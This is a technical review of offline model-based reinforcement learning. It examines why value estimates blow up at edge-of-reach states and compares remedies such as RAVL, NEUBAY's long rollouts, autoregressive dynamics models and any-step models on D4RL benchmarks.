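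The score for HalfCheetah with medium data is probably a misprint. The paper reports a 7% drop, which would put the score near 69.4, but it prints 72.2, the same as in the row below. Whichever figure is right, scores on two HalfCheetah tasks barely change, so the paper's statement that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong for HalfCheetah. It is accurate for Walker2d and for two of the three Hopper datasets.

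In a second test, Sims and colleagues made the change gradual by blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones. They used Walker2d with medium-expert data and trained MOPO at each level of accuracy. MOPO failed as the blended predictions approached the true ones, even with values of λ up to 200.

### Values too large for any reward to explain

The learned model without a penalty also fails. Sims and colleagues found that the estimated Q-values rose past 10¹⁰ during training. About 100 steps count towards the return when γ is 0.99, so if the policy had reached such values by exploiting the model, it would have been collecting imagined rewards of around 10⁸ per step.

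The average imagined reward per step was close to the average under the true dynamics: 4.89 against 5.01 on HalfCheetah with medium data, 2.37 against 2.44 on Hopper with medium-replay data, and 3.96 in both cases on Walker2d with medium-expert data. If no reward exceeds 10, no policy can have a discounted return above 1,000 in the model, however wrong its dynamics are. A Q-value of 10¹⁰ is therefore an error in the value function, even under the learned model's dynamics.

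### How a short rollout leaves a state without a value

A Q-function learns by bootstrapping, which means using one learned value as the target for another. For a transition from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take in s′. The update changes the value at s and relies on the value at s′. The last state of a rollout appears only as s′, because the rollout stops before the policy acts there. Usually this does no harm, since another rollout passes through the same state earlier and training updates its value then.

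An edge-of-reach state is one that some policy can reach on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. Training uses the state's value as a target but never corrects it. More rollouts of the same length don't help, because none of them can include an action taken from that state.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of numbered positions. On each step it can stay or move one position left or right. It earns 1 for every step it stays at position 0 and nothing otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The recordings contain positions 0, 1 and 2, and rollouts last two steps under the true dynamics. A rollout can reach position 4 only on its last step, by moving from 2 to 3 to 4, so position 4 is edge-of-reach. Say the untrained network's value for position 4 happens to be 20.

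| Position | Correct value | Learned value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.56 | 20 (never updated) |
| 3 | 7.29 | 18 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 14.58 |
| 0 | 10 | 13.12 |

Each learned value is 0.9 times the one above it. Moving right from position 0 now looks better than staying there, which would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 13.12, or 12.81. The policy therefore moves away from the only reward in the corridor, although every transition in its training data is correct.

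The false value stays at 20 in this table, but it can grow in a neural network, because raising the value at position 3 also tends to raise the estimate at position 4. If that estimate is always 20% above the value at position 3, each round of updates multiplies the value at position 3 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so it grows ten-billion-fold in about 300 rounds.

The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it selects overestimates even though not every estimate is too high. The same selection effect makes a policy exploit errors in a learned model, but here the errors are in the value function. Model-free offline methods, which learn from the recorded data without a world model, have a related problem because the data include the next state but may not include the action the new policy would take there. Imagined rollouts supply the missing actions, but they leave the value function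 without training data at some states.

### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To check that these states cause the failure, Sims and colleagues built an environment simple enough that every correct value is known. A point moves on a plane, and its next position is its current position plus the action. Rollouts start inside a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30.

Training in the true dynamics of this environment failed in the same way as on D4RL. Performance improved for about 25 rounds. The policy then began to aim at positions it had not visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach positions, whose values nothing could correct. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

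They then repeated the training with the correct values inserted only at edge-of-reach states. This affected 0.4% of the states used in training, and the policy learned the task. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the experiment changes only the suspected cause. The same test can't be run on D4RL, where the correct values are unknown, so the explanation for those tasks rests on similar symptoms.

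### Pessimism about values instead of dynamics

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) replaces the dynamics penalty with several Q-functions, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate in each target. The networks roughly agree where training has updated the values, so using the lowest estimate changes the target little. At an edge-of-reach state, training has not updated the values, and the networks' estimates can differ. If the ten estimates for position 4 in the corridor ranged from 5 to 20, the target would use 5, and the agent would stay at position 0. An extra training term, taken from a model-free method called EDAC, keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

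RAVL no longer collapses when the learned model is replaced by the true dynamics. With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 on the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, including those with random data. In the same comparison, MOBILE averages 80.0, a tuned version of MOPO 70.3, and EDAC, which uses no world model, 76.0. RAVL scores about 13 points higher than EDAC on HalfCheetah with medium and medium-replay data but 11 lower on Hopper with medium data, so the world model adds little on average. Sims and colleagues chose RAVL's settings separately for each dataset.

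RAVL still needs an ensemble of value networks to detect the problem states, and its learned dynamics model is the standard ensemble without a penalty. However, increasing the number of value networks from 2 to 100 lengthened training by only about 1%. For a world model with billions of parameters, extra value networks would take far less compute than extra copies of the model.

### Whether policies still exploit learned models

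The true-dynamics experiment shows that a penalty can help for a reason other than model error. It can't show how much harm model errors do, because it removes them. It also removes the penalty, so a more direct test would take the transitions from the simulator but keep the old penalty, computed by the learned ensemble. If that restored the scores, it would show that the penalty addresses the edge-of-reach problem. Sims and colleagues don't list this set-up among theirs.

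The RAVL paper supports its claim that existing penalties work "accidentally" with a correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks. The correlation is 0.49 on Hopper with medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d with medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah with medium data. Some correlation is expected, because both quantities probably grow with distance from the recorded data, but even at 0.49, one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

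The ordinary imagined rewards are also weaker evidence against exploitation than they appear. A policy that follows Q-values of 10¹⁰ is no longer optimising reward, so it is unlikely to find where the model overestimates it. RAVL gives a fairer test because its policies do learn. Its average score rises only from 93.8 to 96.0 when the true dynamics replace the learned model, which suggests that model errors reduce performance only slightly on these tasks. But its rollouts last at most five steps, so errors have little time to build up, and its pessimism may also lower the values of some states that the model predicts wrongly.

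Sims and colleagues accept that D4RL models are unusually accurate and that other environments may combine both problems. Their experiments on V-D4RL tasks, where the model predicts latent states from camera images, suggest the same. RAVL did better on these tasks when they kept a penalty for disagreement among seven dynamics models. Even then, it averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the same kind of agent without the extra value networks, and scores varied widely between runs.

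Policies can also exploit a learned model when edge-of-reach states can't be the cause. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did so without a value function. In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), policies for a four-legged robot earned high imagined rewards but failed under the real dynamics when they were trained with a weak penalty. The imagined rewards themselves were too high, an error that Sims and colleagues looked for on D4RL and did not find. With a stronger penalty, the imagined and real results agreed.

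A higher D4RL score therefore does not show whether a new uncertainty signal tracks model error or simply increases with distance from the data and so lowers the values of edge-of-reach states. Even a signal that tracked error perfectly would offer no protection at an edge-of-reach state that the model predicts well, and such states should become more common as models improve.

### Longer rollouts as a remedy

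If short rollouts cause the problem, making them longer may help, but it also gives prediction errors more time to compound. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same tradeoff between the bootstrapping errors that accumulate with short rollouts and the model errors that accumulate with long ones.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes down on the side of length. Its method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and often runs rollouts for hundreds of steps. The argument extends the analysis by Sims and colleagues. Suppose each value update along a rollout of H steps adds a fitting error of at most δ, and the value at the last state is wrong by ε. The error at the first state is then at most

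δ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴε

With γ = 0.99, 95% of ε remains after a 5-step rollout, 53% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 512. A longer rollout relies less on the extrapolated value at its end and more on the rewards the model predicts along the way. The bound compares the estimate with the correct value in the learned model, so any error in the model itself is additional. Long rollouts therefore help only if predicted rewards stay more reliable than extrapolated values over hundreds of steps.

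### A policy that works out which model it is in

NEUBAY also has a different objective from the penalty methods. It treats the world models in its ensemble as a rough posterior, meaning a set of possibilities consistent with the data, and maximises the average return across them. A worst-case method would instead maximise return under the least favourable model. Because the correct model is unknown, NEUBAY's policy takes the history of the episode as input, so it can adjust its behaviour as evidence comes in.

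The paper illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so a policy with a large penalty always plays the first. NEUBAY's policy tries the second machine and then keeps playing the better one. If it spent ten plays on a machine that pays out 20% of the time, it would lose about 3 of the expected 50 payouts. If the machine paid out 90% of the time, it could collect close to 90. The policy has this advantage only if it is allowed to experiment after deployment, which may be unacceptable where a bad action is dangerous.

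For robot control, NEUBAY trains 128 models and keeps the 100 with the lowest held-out error. Each rollout uses one model throughout, because a policy can't identify a model that keeps changing, whereas MOPO switches models at every step. Rollouts start from recorded states at any point in an episode and end when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The models also use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Drift then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, though the predictions can still be wrong. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

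On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The paper also repeated the training with a horizon fixed in advance. The table gives average scores over the four D4RL datasets for each body.

| Rollout horizon | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set by disagreement | 74.3 | 76.0 | 90.1 |
| 256 steps | 74.4 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
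| 10 steps | 62.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 3 steps | 35.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

With short rollouts, performance collapses on Hopper and Walker2d but degrades more slowly on HalfCheetah. The true-dynamics experiment showed the same pattern, although these results come from learned models and a different training algorithm. A likely reason is that Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls over, so a bad policy loses nearly all of its return, whereas HalfCheetah episodes don't end after a fall.

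In tests where stricter disagreement limits shortened the rollouts, estimated values rose far above real performance as scores fell, which supports the value-error explanation. The short-horizon runs kept settings tuned for long rollouts, which put them at some disadvantage, but that alone is unlikely to explain scores near zero.

### Where the approach wins and loses

NEUBAY beat the previous best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Across groups of tasks, it scored below the best competing model-based method. NeoRL uses the same three simulated bodies as the D4RL locomotion tasks, but its data is narrower.

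| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best competing model-based method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's results depend on how well the data cover the task. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets of competent behaviour in a narrow range of states. On low-quality datasets, where the slot-machine argument predicts the largest benefit, it was among the best on 5 of 11. It scored 106.4 on Walker2d with medium data, where the previous best was 95.5, but 54.2 on Hopper with medium data, where the best method scored 110.8. It scored almost zero in the large mazes, where the policy often stayed near the start or ran into walls.

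Adding an uncertainty penalty with a weight of 0.2 to NEUBAY raised the Hopper score from 54.2 to 105.8. Distant values have less influence on the result when rollouts are long, so this is some evidence that model errors still matter in that setting. The same weight left the average over the D4RL locomotion tasks almost unchanged, at 80.4, while a weight of 5 lowered it to 57.4. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero or nearly so, even a weight of 0.04 reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. No single weight suited every dataset, a tuning problem that penalty methods already had.

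The policy's memory explains less of the success than the Bayesian argument suggests, and on most locomotion tasks the long rollouts seem to account for most of it. Without memory, the D4RL locomotion average fell only to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose to 66.8. Memory did matter on Hopper with medium-replay data, where removing it cut the score from 110.6 to 47.2, and in the mazes, where the average fell to 1.3.

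### The caution that remains

Uncertainty estimates are still needed without the penalty. NEUBAY uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop each rollout, and its D4RL locomotion average falls to 71.6 when the ensemble is reduced to 20 models and to 65.9 with five. It also trains ten value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates for each target, which is a milder version of RAVL's pessimism. Replacing this method with a standard algorithm lowers the average to about 70.

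Two settings also add some caution. Recorded transitions make up half or more of the training mixture on most datasets, which keeps the policy from relying too heavily on the model. A very low learning rate for the policy's memory network limits overestimation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* chose both settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as Yu and colleagues did for MOPO.

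In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also avoid uncertainty penalties. They instead penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy and limit how far it can move in one update. They draw models from an ensemble and give more weight to those whose predictions fit the current value function. This weighting could backfire if the value function is already too optimistic, because a model that predicts overvalued next states would then fit it well.

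NEUBAY's stopping rule only needs an uncertainty signal that puts severe errors above the threshold, whereas a penalty needs sensible values at every step. In 5 of 18 tests, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was below 0.6, yet the threshold still separated the worst errors from the rest. But those tests replayed recorded actions, and Lu and colleagues found that on HalfCheetah such signals rank errors less well once a policy has learned to exploit the model.

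Using 100 models is practical here because together they have fewer than 15 million parameters, and training the full set of 128 takes about six hours on one GPU. Training that many models the size of Dreamer 4 would be infeasible. A readout from a single model could perhaps replace the ensemble in the stopping rule, but it could not provide the range of alternative models that NEUBAY's policy learns to tell apart.

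## Using the predicted variance of a single autoregressive model

MOPO's penalty is the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, but a single network also predicts a standard deviation. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) tests whether one model could be enough if it described the next state more accurately. It keeps the rest of MOPO and replaces the ensemble with a model that predicts the next state one variable at a time. On Hopper, policies trained in this model beat those trained in the paper's own ensemble on three of four datasets. The experiment is small, and it doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate caused the improvement.

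### Predicting one variable at a time

Hopper's state has 11 variables, which describe the position of the robot's body, the angles of its joints and their velocities. A standard dynamics model takes the current state s and action a and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every variable of the next state s′ at once. Sampling then draws each variable independently. An autoregressive model draws the first variable, uses the result as an extra input when predicting the second, and so on:

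p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′₁ | s, a) × p(s′₂ | s′₁, s, a) × … × p(s′₁₁ | s′₁, …, s′₁₀, s, a)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact for any distribution. In this experiment, the approximation comes from modelling each factor as a normal distribution. Benechehab and colleagues train a separate small network for each factor, so their "single model" is a set of networks that together make one prediction.

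*Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning* (Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas, 2021) illustrates the advantage with a state that records an angle by its sine and cosine. Suppose a model can predict only that a joint's angle will be between 20 and 70 degrees. The sine and cosine could then each be anything from 0.34 to 0.94. Independent draws might make both 0.9, but no angle has that sine and cosine, because their squares must add up to 1. An autoregressive model that has drawn a sine of 0.9 can predict a cosine of 0.44 with almost no uncertainty.

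Hopper records its angles directly, but its variables still depend on each other. For instance, the change in the thigh's angle over one step largely determines the thigh's velocity. On three of the four datasets, the autoregressive model's likelihood score for the thigh's angle and velocity was about ten times the plain model's.

This accuracy takes extra computation. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, point out that sampling a transition takes one network pass for each state variable and one for the reward, or 12 for Hopper. The passes must run one after another, whereas the members of an ensemble can run in parallel, so an autoregressive model may not generate imagined rollouts any faster than five ordinary networks. For a latent state with thousands of numbers, the sequence of passes would be very long.

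### From standard deviation to penalty

With only one model, there is no maximum to take across an ensemble, and the penalised reward becomes

r̃ = r − λ√(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

where σⱼ is the predicted standard deviation of variable j. In the autoregressive model, σⱼ is the uncertainty that remains after the model has drawn the earlier variables. In the joint example, the sine accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty and the cosine adds almost nothing, whereas a model with independent variables counts the same uncertainty twice. The same λ can therefore mean a different amount of caution in the two models.

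The order in which the model predicts the variables can also change the penalty. Suppose one variable is always ten times another. The penalty is 0.1λ if the model predicts the smaller one first, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but λ if it predicts the larger one first. Rescaling the variables beforehand removes this particular problem. Kégl and colleagues found no evidence that the order affects the quality of predictions, but they did not use the standard deviation as a penalty.

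### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the true values are distributed as it predicts. For example, if it predicts a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a true value of 2.1 is at the 0.84 quantile, because the predicted distribution puts 84% of its probability below 2.1. Over many transitions, a calibrated model produces quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predicted standard deviations are too large if the quantiles bunch around 0.5, and usually too small if they bunch near 0 and 1.

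The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance summarises this in one number. It is the largest difference, over all x between 0 and 1, between x and the share of quantiles at or below x, so a perfectly calibrated model has a distance of zero. When errors are normally distributed around zero, a model that predicts twice the true standard deviations has a KS distance of 0.16, and one that predicts three times the true values has a distance of 0.24.

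Benechehab and colleagues measured the KS distance of one-step predictions on a held-out 10% of each dataset. They also simulated ten steps with the recorded actions and calculated R², the share of the variation in the true states that the average prediction explains, where 1 is perfect.

| Hopper data | KS, autoregressive | KS, plain single model | KS, ensemble | Ten-step R², autoregressive | Ten-step R², plain single model | Ten-step R², ensemble |
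| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.134 | 0.146 | 0.217 | 0.501 | 0.802 | 0.944 |
| Medium | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.233 | 0.959 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Medium-replay | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.190 | 0.958 | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Medium-expert | 0.059 | – | 0.227 | 0.881 | – | 0.973 |

The autoregressive model had the best one-step calibration on every dataset, and the ensemble had the worst. The true values' quantiles under the ensemble's predictions bunched around 0.5, which means the ensemble predicted larger errors than it made. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member predicts its own error well, but that combining the members into a mixture adds the differences between their means to the predicted spread. Combining them also cancels some of their errors, which widens the gap between predicted and actual error.

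The size of the effect supports this explanation. If three members are perfectly calibrated and make independent errors, the true value's quantile under the mixture is the average of three independent numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such averages cluster around 0.5, and their KS distance from the uniform distribution is 0.18. The measured distances for the three-member ensemble were between 0.19 and 0.23.

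Overstating every error by the same factor does little harm to a penalty, though, because a smaller λ corrects it. A penalty mainly has to be larger where errors are larger, and the KS distance is a poor test of that. A model that predicted the same standard deviation everywhere could have a low KS distance if the errors were normally distributed overall, but its penalty would be useless. None of the measures in the experiment directly tests how well the standard deviation ranks the errors.

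Benechehab and colleagues found that the autoregressive model was less accurate at ten steps than the plain single model in every setting where they ran both. They attribute this to training for one-step accuracy, because rare large errors add little to the training loss but can compound during a rollout.

### The scores on Hopper

They then trained policies in each model with rollout horizons of 1, 5, 50 and 100 steps and λ values of 0.1, 1, 5 and 25. For the ensemble, they also tried three types of penalty. The table shows D4RL scores for the best settings, averaged over three training runs, with 90% confidence intervals. They skipped the plain model on medium-expert data because of the compute required.

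| Hopper data | Autoregressive model | Plain single model | Ensemble of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 31.3 ± 0.4 | 17.5 ± 8.0 | 32.0 ± 0.2 |
| Medium | 67.0 ± 5.1 | 33.1 ± 4.8 | 14.1 ± 10.8 |
| Medium-replay | 70.6 ± 19.9 | 33.2 ± 1.5 | 29.0 ± 12.9 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 ± 20.4 | – | 32.1 ± 0.5 |

A score of about 30 means the robot does little more than stand up. Only the autoregressive model produced policies that scored clearly higher, and it did so on three datasets.

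The intervals in the table assume a normal distribution, which makes them too narrow for only three runs. Using Student's t distribution, the usual correction, makes them about 1.8 times as wide. With these wider intervals, the autoregressive model is clearly ahead of both alternatives only on the medium data.

The medium data also provide the cleanest comparison of the two single models. Both did best there with λ = 0.1 and five-step rollouts, so they differ mainly in whether they predict the variables in sequence. The autoregressive model scored 67.0 and the other scored 33.1, which is decent evidence that the autoregressive model helped on that dataset, though it comes from a single environment.

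The comparison with the ensemble is weaker because the ensemble had only three members, fewer than MOPO's, and reused network settings chosen for the plain single model. Lu and colleagues' tuned ensembles reached 69.3 on medium data and 90.8 on medium-replay data, even with an older version of D4RL that has worse Hopper recordings. MOReL's published scores are higher than the autoregressive model's on all four datasets, including 95.4 on medium and 108.7 on medium-expert data. COMBO, which makes its value estimates pessimistic without measuring model uncertainty, also outperforms the autoregressive model on every dataset except random, and even simple imitation does much better than it on medium-expert data.

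### Did the penalty make the difference?

The best λ was 0.1 on three of the four datasets for the autoregressive model and on all four for the plain model. This was the smallest value tested, and Benechehab and colleagues report no run without a penalty.

Such a penalty may be very weak, by a rough calculation. On medium data, the autoregressive model's one-step R² is 0.9996, so its typical error is about 2% of a variable's normal variation. If every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, eleven errors of this size combine to about 0.07. With λ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts less than 0.01 per step from a reward that includes 1 for every step the robot stays upright. The penalty could be much larger in unfamiliar states, but without a zero-penalty run we cannot tell whether it mattered.

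The autoregressive model may have helped simply by producing more realistic next states. Zhang and colleagues found such benefits without any uncertainty penalty. Their autoregressive models gave held-out data a higher likelihood than standard models did on every task they report. The autoregressive models also better predicted which existing policies would earn the highest returns. On a simulated humanoid running task, the rank correlation between predicted and real returns was 0.90 for the autoregressive model and 0.35 for the standard one.

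Dependence between variables doesn't always matter, however. Kégl and colleagues compared models on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum must be swung upright. An ensemble of ordinary networks reached 99% of the best achievable performance when the state used sines and cosines, and the autoregressive model reached 98%. The agent kept collecting new data, so it could correct a model whose predictions were physically impossible, which an offline agent can't do.

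Benechehab and colleagues conclude that one-step calibration is especially important. On the medium data, the rank correlation between calibration and policy score was 1.0. But they compared only three models, and the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. On the random data, the average scores give a correlation of −0.5, because the worst-calibrated model had the highest score.

They also suggest that only one-step errors matter to a policy whose value function learns from one step at a time. This is doubtful for 100-step rollouts, which the best autoregressive runs used on three datasets, because later steps start from states that earlier errors have distorted. On Acrobot, ten-step accuracy predicted performance best, although the controller compared ten-step action sequences and so relied directly on long predictions.

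No published work appears to have replicated the Hopper result in other environments, and recent methods still use ensembles. *MOBODY* (2025) takes its reward penalty from seven models. Lin and colleagues train a pool of 100, each of which treats the variables of the next state as independent. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) combines the two approaches. It trains several autoregressive models that predict the variables in different random orders, and discards most imagined trajectories on which the models disagree strongly. Comparing one autoregressive model with several, both with and without a penalty, would show how much of the Hopper improvement came from better predictions and how much from the uncertainty estimate.

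### Choosing a policy by its real return

During training, Benechehab and colleagues repeatedly tested each policy in the simulator and kept the one with the highest real return. They acknowledge that a standalone offline method couldn't do this, but argue that the comparison is fair because they treat every model the same way.

The same treatment can still favour unstable training. Suppose two methods average 50 across 100 saved policies, but their scores have standard deviations of 5 and 20. If the scores vary independently, the best saved policies score about 62.5 and 100. Some of that advantage may be real, because the policy changes during training, but an offline user can't tell which saved policy is best.

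This selection rule can also hide the failure that a penalty is supposed to prevent. Kidambi and colleagues found that policies trained without MOReL's threshold often did well at first and then collapsed. Keeping only the best policy would leave that collapse out of the results. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem in their tuned runs by averaging scores over the last ten rounds of training.

It is hard to choose λ without real tests. Prediction error on held-out data doesn't help, because λ changes the policy but not the model. Imagined return can be misleading. For the four-legged robot in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, choosing λ by imagined return would have favoured values of 0.5 or less, which let the policy exploit the model, over 1, the value that worked. Imagined return can also mislead when deciding when to stop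 training, because it can keep rising while real return falls.

Another option is to select policies using the learned value function. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does this for policies that control how long buses wait at stops, using the average value estimate at the end of training. On D4RL, this rule could select the worst policies, since Sims and colleagues saw value estimates above 10¹⁰ in failed runs.

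Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that many papers in effect train a set of policies offline and then choose one by testing in the real environment, which makes scores hard to compare when the amount of testing differs. They propose reporting performance for each number of test episodes allowed. In their procedure, a selection algorithm chooses among eight policies and sees the return of one episode at a time. The Hopper search allowed far more testing, with 16 combinations of λ and horizon for each single model, 48 combinations of settings for the ensemble, and tests throughout training. The ensemble's larger search should have favoured it, so the difference in search size doesn't explain the autoregressive model's lead.

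In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) select settings without any real tests. They train an ensemble of dynamics models and tune it until its disagreement roughly matches its prediction error. They then run each candidate policy in the models and choose the one with the highest median return. On 18 of 28 tuning tasks, which included tasks for MOPO and MOReL, the median return had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real return. This is promising, but the evidence was weaker on the other ten tasks. The method also needs an ensemble, so someone who removes the ensemble from the penalty to save computation may have to train one anyway to choose λ.

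### What predicted variance can't learn from recordings

A more basic objection applies however well an experiment selects its policies. If e is the difference between the true value and the predicted mean, the training loss for one variable is, apart from a constant,

ln σ + e²/(2σ²)

The first term discourages large standard deviations, and the second discourages standard deviations that are small compared with the error. For a group of inputs that share the same σ, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average of e². The network therefore learns to predict the typical size of its errors on recorded states and actions, but nothing in the loss makes σ rise for other states and actions.

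A model trained on slow walking might predict a standard deviation of 0.02 for a running robot when its actual error is 0.5. Held-out recordings of slow walking would not reveal this. Two models that make the same predictions on the recorded states have the same KS distance, even if only one predicts a larger standard deviation in unfamiliar states. Entropy, another common measure of spread, has the same weakness. For a normal distribution it equals ½ ln(2πeσ²), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, so it depends only on σ and is too low whenever the predicted σ is too low.

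Neural networks can fail in this way because they sometimes turn very different inputs into nearly identical internal features, a problem known as feature collapse. The network then predicts nearly the same standard deviation for unfamiliar and familiar states. Lu and colleagues mention feature collapse when discussing why their penalties often missed states far from the data.

Predicted variance also mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone. Benechehab and colleagues reply that the D4RL locomotion tasks are deterministic, so all the error comes from limited data or a network that can't represent the dynamics exactly.

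Determinism doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar states. It also means that a sufficiently flexible network could fit every recorded transition exactly, in which case the loss would push σ towards zero at all of them. The standard deviation is informative on these tasks only because the network's fit is imperfect.

In practice, predicted variance can still rise where a model is wrong. In tests by Lu and colleagues, MOPO's penalty ranked errors almost as well as the ensemble standard deviation did, even when policies were exploiting a Hopper model. But MOPO uses several networks, which may extrapolate differently, so its penalty is high in an unfamiliar state if just one of them predicts high variance there. A single model has no other network to compensate when its own predicted variance is too low, and Benechehab and colleagues did not test how well its standard deviation ranks errors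 once a policy has learned to exploit it.

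## Comparing predictions made from different past states

A one-step model gives only one prediction for each state and action, with nothing to compare it to. *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gets several predictions from one network by starting it from different points in the past. The any-step dynamics model (ADM) uses the disagreement among these predictions as its uncertainty signal, and the ADMPO method trains a policy with this model. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the network so that policies can learn from full-horizon rollouts.

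The second paper also retested the first model. ADM's signal tracked error much better than an ensemble's did, yet ADMPO's policies got far worse when the rollouts lasted a whole episode. This result counts against judging a signal by how well it tracks error.

### Several predictions from one network

ADM takes a state and the next k actions and predicts the state k steps later, for any k from 1 to a maximum m, usually between 2 and 5. For example, it can predict s₁₀ from s₉ and one action, or from s₇ and three actions. Its core is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time, updating a memory vector at each step. Training on recorded sequences raises the likelihood the model assigns to the recorded state at every value of k.

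In the recorded data, the predictions from s₇, s₈ and s₉ all have the same target, so training pushes them towards agreement. Outside that data, nothing forces a three-step prediction to match three successive one-step predictions. But the predictions share almost all their weights, so they can also share the same errors, perhaps more easily than separately trained networks can.

With longer jumps, the model also predicts from its own output less often, so errors compound more slowly. At each step of a rollout, ADMPO draws k at random and predicts the next state from the state k steps back. This varies the predicted trajectory much as switching between ensemble members does.

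### Parallel rollouts in ADM-v2

The original network takes the starting state as input with every action. ADM-v2 instead uses an encoder to turn the starting state into the GRU's initial memory. The GRU then takes only actions as input, and a decoder turns its memory into a mean and a standard deviation for the state and the reward at each step. One pass through the actions therefore gives a prediction for every step.

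This allows m sequences of predictions, which the paper calls timelines, to run side by side. Suppose m is 3. A rollout starts from a recorded segment containing s₀, s₁ and s₂, and the policy takes over at s₂. The timelines then work as follows:

| Predicted state | Timeline 1 | Timeline 2 | Timeline 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₃ | 3 steps from s₀ | 2 steps from s₁ | 1 step from s₂ |
| s₄ | 1 step from its own s₃ | 3 steps from s₁ | 2 steps from s₂ |
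| s₅ | 2 steps from its own s₃ | 1 step from its own s₄ | 3 steps from s₂ |
| s₆ | 3 steps from its own s₃ | 2 steps from its own s₄ | 1 step from its own s₅ |

After three steps, a timeline passes its predicted state back through the encoder and starts again, and only one timeline restarts at each step. At every step, the program picks one of the three predictions at random as the imagined state, the policy chooses an action for that state, and all three timelines receive the action. With m = 5, each timeline re-encodes its own prediction about 200 times in a 1,000-step episode, whereas a one-step model feeds back its output at every step.

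The compute savings are modest at this scale. For Hopper, ADM-v2 has 1.06 million parameters and the ensemble in the same paper has 1.80 million, but ADM-v2 generates imagined steps somewhat more slowly. The original ADMPO had about half as many parameters as MOPO, but with m = 5 on Hopper it used 7.9 GB of GPU memory, compared with MOPO's 3.5 GB. A very large model would benefit more from a single set of weights, but it would still have to produce m predictions per step.

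### From disagreement to a penalty

Let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and standard deviation that timeline k predicts for one state variable, and let μ̄ be the average of the means. The uncertainty for that variable is

U = (1/m) Σₖ (σₖ² + μₖ²) − μ̄²

and the total is the sum over all state variables. This equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means, the same formula as the ensemble variance that Lu and colleagues tested. It therefore mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge in the ADMPO paper.

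Here is an example with three timelines and one variable, a joint's velocity:

| Action | Timeline 1 | Timeline 2 | Timeline 3 | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 2.1 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Unfamiliar | 2.0 ± 0.1 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.380 | 0.427 |

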